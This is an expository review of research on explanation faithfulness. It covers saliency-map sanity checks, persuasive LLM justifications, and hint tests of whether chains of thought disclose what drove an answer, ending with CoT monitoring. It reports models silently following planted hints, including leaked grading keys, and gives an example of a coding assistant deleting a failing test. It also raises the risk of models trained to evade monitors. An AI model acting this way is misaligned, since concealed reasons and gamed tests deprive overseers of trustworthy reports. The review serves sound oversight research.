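Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, measure how short a faithful explanation can be with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV). They compare a person with a reference, such as the typical values in the population, and count how many features must be switched from one's values to the other's to change the decision. In their example, the reference applicant has a mortgage, a bachelor's degree and a loan request of 5,000 to 10,000, and is classified as low risk. The applicant whose decision is being explained rents, has a high school education and requests more than 10,000,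 and is classified as high risk.

Starting from the reference, changing only the loan amount is enough to produce a high-risk rating, so the number of changes needed, called SEV⁺, is 1. Starting from the person's actual application, lowering the loan amount is not enough to remove the high-risk rating. Either housing or education must also change, so the corresponding count, SEV⁻, is 2. Both counts are exact because they come from running the model on altered applications. A bank can also exclude features that nobody can change, such as age.

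This avoids the counting argument because the explanation describes very little. Naming one feature out of a hundred takes about 7 bits, and from those bits the reader learns what the model does with one other application. Sun and colleagues report that most common types of model already have low SEVs without being sparse, and that adding a penalty during training lowers them further without loss of accuracy.

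The explanation depends on the reference, so a different idea of the typical applicant could produce a different reason. It is also not always unique. In the example, "amount and housing" and "amount and education" are equally short, so the bank must either report both or choose one arbitrarily to show the applicant.

A sufficient explanation makes a broader claim, that the features it names guarantee the decision whatever the values of the others. Such lists are often long, and the usual remedy is to shorten them and accept some exceptions. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) illustrate this with an approved loan. A guarantee might need six conditions, on such things as income, debt, employment and citizenship. If the explanation names only an income of at least 65,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30%, perhaps 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions would still be rejected. The shorter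 explanation is *probabilistic*, and it is accurate as long as it states the 2% exception rate.

Finding the best short list is hard in general because an algorithm has to search through the possible lists and, for each one, work out how the model treats every input that matches it. Getting reliably close to the shortest list that meets a given error rate is computationally intractable in the worst case for neural networks, and even for decision trees.

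Koriche and colleagues extend the idea to weighted lists. Each input is a row of conditions coded +1 if true and −1 if false, and the explanation is a weighted sum of at most k of them. They require the sum to equal the model's output for the case being explained, a requirement they call anchoring. For example, an interest rate of 8% might break down into −3 percentage points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history.

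They then separate two kinds of error. *Fidelity error* is the average squared gap between the weighted sum and the model's output over random variations of the case, scaled so that a gap between +1 and −1 counts as 1. *Relevance error* measures how far the model's output for the case differs from its output for the variations that the explanation does not distinguish from it. For a yes-or-no model, it is the share of those variations that get the opposite decision.

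A low fidelity error limits the relevance error only loosely. In the main experiments, each condition keeps its value with a probability of 0.73, so all five named conditions keep their values in about 21% of the variations. If an anchored explanation's errors all fell in those variations, its average error there would be 1/0.21, or about 4.8, times its overall average. An explanation without anchoring has no such limit, because its weighted sum can be wrong about the case it explains.

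LIME does not require anchoring. Koriche and colleagues compared it with an exact solver for their own problem, using five conditions and ten cases from each of 16 datasets. LIME's sum missed the model's output in all 160 cases. On most datasets its fidelity error was nevertheless as low as the solver's or lower, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 and tied on the other. Three of the classification datasets show the pattern:

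| Dataset | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Nomao | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.225 |

On Nomao, LIME is more faithful on average than the anchored explanation. But 40% of the cases that meet the conditions in LIME's explanation get the opposite decision, compared with 22% for the anchored explanation. Someone who reads that five conditions explain a decision will apply that explanation to other cases that meet them. More samples did not help LIME, because the constraint it lacks has nothing to do with the amount of data.

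The anchored figures also roughly measure how short an explanation can be for small but real trained networks. Five conditions are nearly sufficient for credit approval, where fewer than 1% of lookalikes get a different decision. They are clearly not sufficient on Nomao, or on a speed-dating dataset where 20% of lookalikes get a different decision. Some of the error may come from the test, because the researchers split each numerical feature into four brackets and flipped every condition independently. Many of the variations therefore describe people who are in two income brackets at once, or in none.

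## Why convincing explanations can be unfaithful

The checks on LIME and on the anchored explanations compared each explanation with what the model did on other inputs. An easier method is to show people explanations and ask which ones make sense, as in the study where 65 students rated saliency maps. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this cannot test faithfulness. To recognise a faithful explanation, people would need to know how the model reached its output, and then they would not need the explanation. They can only judge whether it resembles the reasons they would expect.

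### Ears or snow

Suppose an image classifier has learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. One saliency map for such a photograph highlights the snow, and another highlights the wolf's ears. Raters who know what wolves look like will mostly prefer the ears. A developer who keeps the map with the higher rating discards the faithful explanation, and may not find out that the classifier also labels a husky in snow as a wolf.

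Now suppose the developer has a classifier that does use the ears. The raters see the same photograph and the same two maps, so they give the same ratings, but this time the map they prefer is correct. The developer therefore cannot tell from the ratings which classifier they have. They can find out by replacing the snow in the photograph with grass, which lowers the wolf score of the classifier that uses snow but does not change the score of the other.

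Comparing explanations with evidence that annotators marked in advance has the same flaw. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation method should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, but annotators mark the evidence a model should use.

They also reject the more objective-sounding test of whether explanations help people make better decisions. They imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the classifier more often when it is right. Their decisions improve even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the classifier works.

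### Saliency maps that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a way to test saliency maps without relying on human judgement. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and measured how much its maps changed. They either randomised all the layers in turn, starting at the output, or randomised a single layer and kept the rest. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which networks can memorise but cannot generalise from, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

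Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomised, but Guided Backprop maps hardly changed, even when every layer was random. Guided Backprop calculates the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network, which gives clean pictures with sharp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, hardly changed either.

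Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. Its map of a bird still showed the bird's shape after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The method multiplies averaged gradients by the image (or by its difference from a reference image), so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are noise.

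Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that survived with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The two look very similar. A network with a single layer of small filters shows how this can happen. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which of the nine neurons around that pixel are active. In a uniform area such as the sky, the same neurons are active everywhere, so the map is flat. At the outline of an object, the pattern of active neurons changes, and so does the map. This happens even if the filter's weights are random.

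An outline also looks right to people because they expect the evidence to be in the object. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted beside the label "bird" is likely to take it as confirmation that the network based its prediction on the bird.

### Later criticism of the test

A map can also stay the same because of the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map could reasonably highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from a random network's. In one task, each image put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained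 one, so it passed this test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with the scoring. A common way to compare the maps from before and after randomization is structural similarity, which is close to zero for two unrelated patterns of noise. A method that outputs pure noise therefore gets an almost perfect score. Gradient maps may do well partly because they are noisy.

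They also showed that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only some layers are randomised. Suppose the researchers randomise only the later layers, and the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake. The output cannot depend on the lake, whatever the later layers compute, so the lake should be dark in a faithful map both before and after randomisation.

In their own experiments, Guided Backprop scored badly when they randomised the model's weights, but it clearly beat the plain gradient when they blurred parts of the image and compared the maps with the effect on the output. This is some evidence in its favour, though blurring an object's outlines probably makes most classifiers perform worse, whatever they have learned.

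Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of faithfulness, while Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it to complement other tests, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

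The choice of similarity measure can decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of an image classifier that produces its own importance maps. The cosine similarity between the old and new maps, which is 1 for maps with identical proportions, was 0.963, so the maps seemed almost unchanged. But the top 10% of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is a poor way to compare maps whose scores are all positive and fairly even. For example, the scores (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) rank three patches in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

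On images where a trained and a random network should differ, the test is still good at catching a method that ignores the model. Ranking methods by how much their maps change seems unjustified, because noise scores so well on that measure.

### How persuasive written explanations are

Language models can write a fluent justification for almost any answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible but questionably faithful, and cites two studies as evidence that such explanations persuade people even when the answer is wrong.

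In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how plausible the answers to 100 commonsense questions were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each question had a right and a wrong answer, and GPT-4o had written arguments for and against them. An argument for a wrong answer raised its average rating by 0.47 on one set of questions and 0.45 on the other. Arguments for right answers unexpectedly lowered their ratings, by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it.

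The other study, *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), had 205 participants. When they based their trust on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59 on a seven-point scale). When they relied on what they already knew, the gap was much larger (4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones).

In both studies, the researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so it was not explaining an answer it had reached by itself. The results therefore cannot show how often real self-explanations are unfaithful, but they show that a text can persuade people even when it has no connection to the reasons behind an answer.

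Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used answers that a model had actually produced. Participants judged whether DeepSeek R1 had solved difficult exam problems correctly, and half of its answers were wrong. There were 25 people in each group:

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
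|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An explanation arguing that the answer is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative. Their figures support this only partly, because acceptance rose much more for right answers than for wrong ones. Each percentage is also based on about 100 judgements, so a rise from 54.2% to 58.0% could easily be due to chance. The advantage of giving both sides is promising but needs to be tested in a larger study.

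Participants rated the one-sided explanation as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those explanations afterwards. They rated R1's own reasoning text as helpful in only 56.5% of cases.

### Predicting what the model will do next

A faithful explanation should help someone predict how the model will behave on similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into a test:

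1. A language model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Another language model predicts the answer to the new case, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it.
4. The model under test answers the new case, and the researchers score both predictions.

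They then calculate

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Unlike the decision test that Jacovi and Goldberg reject, this test measures accuracy in predicting the model's answers, whether or not those answers are right. The explanations in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary example would not help, because knowing that the classifier was right about one text does not show how it will classify another.

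Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. The explanations were still far from complete, and random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B had a gain of 35.6%, but knowing its most likely answer to every question would have given a gain of 77.8%.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five of their predictor models to the wrong answer. This happened in about 7% of cases for the frontier models of the time and up to 15% for small ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers are equal. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women, even though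 the numbers were still equal.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This reduced the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own reasons, which Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt. But the substitutes kept roughly nine tenths of the gain, even though they were written with no information about the original model except its answer. So on ordinary questions, a sensible guess at a model's reasons is usually fairly good.

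The results may not extend to harder settings. The average gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. The models also had no clear incentive to conceal anything. A good average doesn't rule out a few dangerous failures.

### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, directly rewarded two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, for faithful explanations. They inserted text into a question, checked whether the model's answer changed, and rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if the answer changed and leaving it out otherwise. For example, suppose a question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention that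 word. In a separate experiment, they inserted an opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A.

Before training, there was almost no correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. After training on inserted opinions, the correlation was 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, and it reached 0.691 on question types not in the training data. If half of all insertions change the answer and the explanations mention half of all insertions, a correlation of 0.664 means that the explanations are correct for about 83% of insertions. For single words, the correlations were lower: 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen.

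The models' disclosure mostly did not generalize. Llama trained on single words reached only 0.178 on opinions, and training on opinions did not carry over to single words. Before training, Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models' answers drifting towards the labels.

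The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no insertion. This could make the explanations less convincing or less useful, but the researchers did not measure plausibility.

### Whether plausibility and faithfulness have to conflict

A faithful explanation of the classifier that uses snow has to mention the snow, and a rater who expects it to mention ears will find it less convincing. This conflict between faithfulness and plausibility depends on what the rater believes, which can change. Someone who has watched the classifier label a husky in snow as a wolf will find the snow explanation convincing. The conflict between faithfulness and stability is different, because learning more about an unstable model doesn't make its SHAP scores stable.

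Plausibility and faithfulness therefore don't conflict in principle. The explanations swapped between models suggest that models commonly use the features people expect, in which case the most plausible explanation is often close to the truth. But when a model uses something that people consider irrelevant, choosing by plausibility favours a false explanation. People most need an explanation in these cases, because the model is probably doing something its developers did not intend.

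This selection can also happen unintentionally. Palod and colleagues suspect that language models write such persuasive explanations because their training rewards responses that users like. Developers who want explanations to be both faithful and plausible can first test them against the model's behaviour, then use human ratings only to choose among those that pass.

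## Whether a readable chain of thought reports what drove the answer

A chain of thought can influence a model's answer, unlike an explanation written after the answer, because a language model writes one word or word fragment at a time and computes each one from all the text so far, including its own. If a model multiplying 17 by 24 first writes 340 and 68, it can get its answer by adding those written numbers. Changing the 68 to 78 before the model continues might well lead it to answer 418.

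A chain of thought can be faithful in two senses. It is faithful in the causal sense if the answer depends on it, and in the reporting sense if it states what drove the answer.

A chain of thought can influence the answer without reporting what drove it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a prompt contains a multiple-choice question and a remark that a professor favours B. A model might write an argument for B that leaves out the professor, then choose B because of that argument. A reader would not learn that the professor's remark had prompted the argument. Another model might settle on B immediately because of the remark, then write that it is following the professor. Its report would be accurate but would have no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence from Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing long after they have settled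 on an answer.

### The hint test

Most measurements of the reporting sense use planted hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows the usual procedure:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the researcher concludes that the hint caused the change, and otherwise drops the case.
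4. The faithfulness rate is the share of the remaining cases in which the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added cues to prompts, such as an expert's suggested answer, and found that the cues changed models' answers even though the models did not mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as a test of whether the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer, and the results contradict that simple causal picture.

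In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When the hint claimed to come from unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

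Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Five kinds of written hint changed an answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. The last column gives the rates from a more lenient classifier.

| Model | Answers changed by a hint | Acknowledged the hint (Sonnet judge) | Acknowledged the hint (lenient classifier) |
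|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 750 | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 900 | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 732 | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 580 | 56.9% | 80.2% |
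| QwQ-32B | 982 | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7% | 37.1% |

These rates don't measure how often hints change a model's answers. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints much more often than Seed-1.6-Flash, but hints also changed its answers more than twice as often. It therefore had more unacknowledged cases by the Sonnet judge's count, about 415 compared with 369.

Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged a supposed earlier answer of their own in 35.5% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, a leaked grading key in 77.7% and an answer from unauthorised access in 79.4%. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to discuss apparent rule-breaking openly, and that admitting to having deferred to an expert or an earlier answer may conflict with their training to reason independently.

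A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final responses, so readers who see only the final response learn much less. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this gap suppression, but part of it may exist because final responses are short and the prompt asked only for an answer.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's test, and 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on the classifier. Young's hints were also more explicit than Anthropic's, so the studies are not directly comparable. But Young's two figures come from the same texts.

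*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examines this disagreement. The lenient classifier first searches for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counts any match as an acknowledgement. It sends only the texts with no match to a panel of three language models. The Sonnet judge reads every text and decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours B, then works through the question and presents B as its own conclusion. The lenient classifier counts this as faithful, but the Sonnet judge may not.

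For the professor's opinion, the lenient classifier gave a rate of 97.3% and the Sonnet judge 53.9%. Of the 885 texts on which they disagreed, the lenient classifier accepted 883. Model rankings also differ, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the lenient classifier and seventh by the Sonnet judge. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the two classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with that difference.

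A mention may be enough for someone who only wants to know that a professor's opinion was in the prompt. Someone who wants to know why the model chose B needs the stricter standard, but a judge applying it has to interpret the text and may misread it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared their own judge model's labels with manual ones. The two agreed 80% of the time, which was possible because most of the texts contained no mention. Only 36% of the mentions the judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

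### When a hint acts through the text without appearing in it

Zaman and Srivastava also object to the hint test, because a short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They applied the test to three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed. They then checked the failures with two measures of causal faithfulness.

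One measure replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The answer changed for more than 20% of the failed texts in many settings, and for 60% in one setting. The other measure retrains the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then checks whether its immediate answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that could be tested contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

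To find out how the hint reached the answer, Zaman and Srivastava separated two routes. Let x be the question and c the chain of thought written without the hint. Let x_h be the question with the hint and c_h the chain of thought written with it. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

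The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is removed but the reasoning it produced is kept. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 0.30 with only the hint and 0.50 with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.40, so the new reasoning alone has more influence than the hint alone.

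For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the texts did not mention the professor. The direct effect usually dominated when the prompt contained the answer in a metadata tag, and the indirect effect when black squares marked the suggested option. For a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata tag was negative, meaning the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

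So the text is often part of what causes the answer, not just a justification added afterwards. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* makes a similar argument, and suggests that models leave hints out because mentioning them doesn't help produce the answer. This supports the view that the text is faithful in the causal sense. But a reader who wants to know whether the professor's opinion mattered sees only an argument for B, and can't tell that the model would have argued for C without the hint.

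Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence for incompleteness is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought per question and measured the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma at k = 16. But a low, steady rate of mentions is enough to produce that figure. If each chain of thought has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. The result shows that the model can mention the professor, but a user who gets one response will usually get one that doesn't.

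### Testing the tests

When measures disagree, it is hard to tell which is right. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that without knowing a model's actual reasoning, we have no gold standard, and every existing measure is a proxy. The hint test avoids this problem by planting one known influence, but it doesn't measure the other influences on the answer.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits what a model has learned so that the reason for its answer is known. Suppose researchers edit one copy of a model to place the Colosseum in Paris and another to place it in Lyon. Both copies should answer yes when asked whether the Colosseum is in France. The explanation "because it is in Paris" is faithful only to the first copy, so a good measure applied to that copy should score it higher than "because it is in Lyon". A measure's *diagnosticity*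 is the share of such pairs that it ranks correctly.

Both explanations in this example support the same answer, so a measure cannot succeed just by checking whether an explanation fits the answer. But the method depends on the edit working as intended. If the edited model instead answered from some other association between the Colosseum and France, neither explanation would be faithful, and the benchmark would count a measure as wrong for rating both unfaithful.

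### Hints that need no reasoning

Another objection to the hint test is that its hints are too easy to use. A model can read "the answer is B" and choose B without any reasoning, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. Anthropic's researchers limited their conclusions to settings where the model does not need a chain of thought. They also found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, but this does not answer the objection, because the hints were just as easy to use on those questions.

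METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests the objection with harder clues. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected maths problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, which made guessing impractical. A model that got one right had therefore almost certainly used the clue in its prompt. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to brainteasers buried in emails. METR classified a clue as requiring a chain of thought if a model answering immediately gave the clue's answer a probability of 1% or less.

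In 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. This standard is relaxed, because a model that shows all the steps passes even if it lies about where they came from. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model passes if it claims to have dreamt that it should multiply 8 by 2 and later adds 7. When METR required models to mention that they were using a clue, they did so unreliably, even with complex clues.

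Hard clues therefore make the working visible, but they do not make models disclose its source. The visible working is roughly what one would expect, since a calculation that a model can do only in writing has to appear in the text in some form. That form could have been unreadable, but METR found that it rarely was. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. Models that use a clue without such prompting might write about it differently.

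Newer models show a similar pattern. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families. Their simple hints stated the answer. A complex hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the right option as (X + D) mod 4, which is (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or C.

Dhoot and Hao counted how often models chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often models chose that answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was never more than 5. Dhoot and Hao note that this could be because the models were unable to use complex hints silently or because they were less inclined to follow them.

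A second experiment suggests that ability is not the whole explanation. Dhoot and Hao varied how much each model needed its chain of thought to decode a hint, and found little or no relation between this need and whether the model left the hint unmentioned. Even models that could decode a hint without writing anything down mostly mentioned it. Dhoot and Hao warn that models could stop mentioning hints if developers trained them to evade monitors.

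Which hints require written reasoning can also change as models improve. Most of the models could not find the remainder of a product such as 381 × 350 without a chain of thought, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could. The task is easier than it looks, since only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder.

The objection largely explains why models often don't mention the hints in hint tests, but such omissions can still be harmful. An applicant's postcode can sway a lender's model without the model having to work anything out, and its chain of thought may discuss only income and debt. Hint tests are a reasonable stand-in for that kind of influence, but a poor one for a plan that takes many steps to work out.

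### How people read the steps

Even when the steps that mattered are in the text, readers may not recognise them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought affect later ones. They removed one sentence at a time from 30 texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written while solving simple maths problems. They then had the model rewrite a later sentence and checked whether the later sentence's meaning changed. The model generated text without random sampling, so any change came from the removal.

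Eighty participants with university degrees then answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a target sentence and four earlier ones, and chose which of the four would change the target if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and no one scored above 48%. Neither a technical background nor experience with AI helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

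One question concerned a runner who does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restated the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct option was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead began by considering what it should find first.

This example also shows a limit of the test, because a participant could understand the calculation perfectly and still get the question wrong. The restated facts are still in the original problem, so the model can do without the restatement, and removing the "Hmm" sentence may change only the order in which the model writes things. The study shows that people are bad at predicting how a sentence affects the wording that follows, but not that they would miss a wrong number or a hint that the model openly relied on.

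Results also depended on the model. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below chance. Readers of Qwen's texts apparently tended to choose sentences that looked important but weren't.

### Training a model so that others can follow its reasoning

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, used other language models as readers and trained a model to write reasoning that they could continue correctly. The method works as follows:

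1. The model in training, called the speaker, writes a chain of thought and an answer.
2. The researchers keep only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the chain of thought.
3. Three listener models each continue from every shortened version and give an answer, without seeing the speaker's.
4. The speaker gets a reward for each of the nine answers that match its own, whether or not its own is correct.

Rewarding these matches alone lowered accuracy, so the researchers added a separate stage that trains the model on correct final answers but not on the reasoning text. They call the combined method REMUL.

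They measured the reporting sense of faithfulness by how often the model attributed a changed answer to a planted hint. One of their measures of the causal sense cuts the reasoning short at several points and makes the model answer immediately. The score is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to answer correctly. For legibility, another language model rated how easy the text was to follow. The table gives averages over four sets of reasoning problems for the speaker Qwen3-14B:

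| What training rewarded | Accuracy | Attributed the change to the hint | Need for its reasoning | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 93.2 |
| Matching listeners only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 94.7 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 91.1 |
| Both in a single reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 93.2 |
| Mentioning hints only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | not reported |
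| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 94.1 |

Faithfulness rose and legibility increased by 1.5 points when the only training reward was for matching listeners. Training only for correct answers raised accuracy but lowered both measures of faithfulness and reduced legibility by 2.1 points. This is probably because a reward for the final answer gives the model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable, or even to use it.

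After being trained only to mention hints, the model mentioned them far more often but depended less on its reasoning, so it became more faithful in one sense and less faithful in the other. It had learned to produce the statement that the test checks for, which is a reason to distrust a high hint score from a model trained to mention hints.

Matching listeners is an imperfect target too, because a listener may reach the speaker's answer when the question makes it obvious, whatever the speaker wrote. The speaker could also earn the reward by stating its answer in the first few lines. However, cutting the reasoning short did more harm on average after training than before, which suggests that the speaker had not mainly learned to do this. Using several different listeners also seems to matter. With a single listener chosen at random, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model on both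 problem sets the researchers checked.

The legibility result calls for some caution because all the scores were already above 90, the changes were small, and no people took part. Levy and colleagues' participants did poorly on texts that were easy to read sentence by sentence, so a high legibility score doesn't mean that readers can tell which steps mattered.

The conflict with accuracy depended partly on how the researchers combined the two goals. When they added the two rewards, accuracy and the hint rate both fell below the untrained model's. REMUL, which trained for the goals separately, improved on the untrained model in every column of the table but was less accurate than training for correct answers alone. The choice of training problems also mattered. When the researchers trained REMUL on logic problems from one of the four test sets, accuracy on that set rose from 75.3% to 83.0%,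 but the share of changed answers that the model attributed to the hint fell from 63.0% to 61.3%.

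## Length, coverage and consistency of chains of thought used for monitoring

A chain of thought can reveal trouble without fully explaining what drove the answer. If a coding assistant writes that it cannot fix a bug and will delete the failing test instead, the reader knows enough to step in. People cannot read millions of these texts, so the reader is usually another language model, called a monitor, which flags suspicious cases. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from a model's reasoning and output, whether the output has a property of interest, such as an error. It therefore depends on the property and the monitor as well as the text.

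### Why a faithful text can be useless to a monitor

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a chain from the model to its reasoning text, then to its output, and then to the monitor. Faithfulness concerns the link between the model and the text, while monitorability concerns whether the monitor reaches the right verdict from the text and the output. Li and colleagues argue that evidence about one does not establish the other, and give a case study in each direction.

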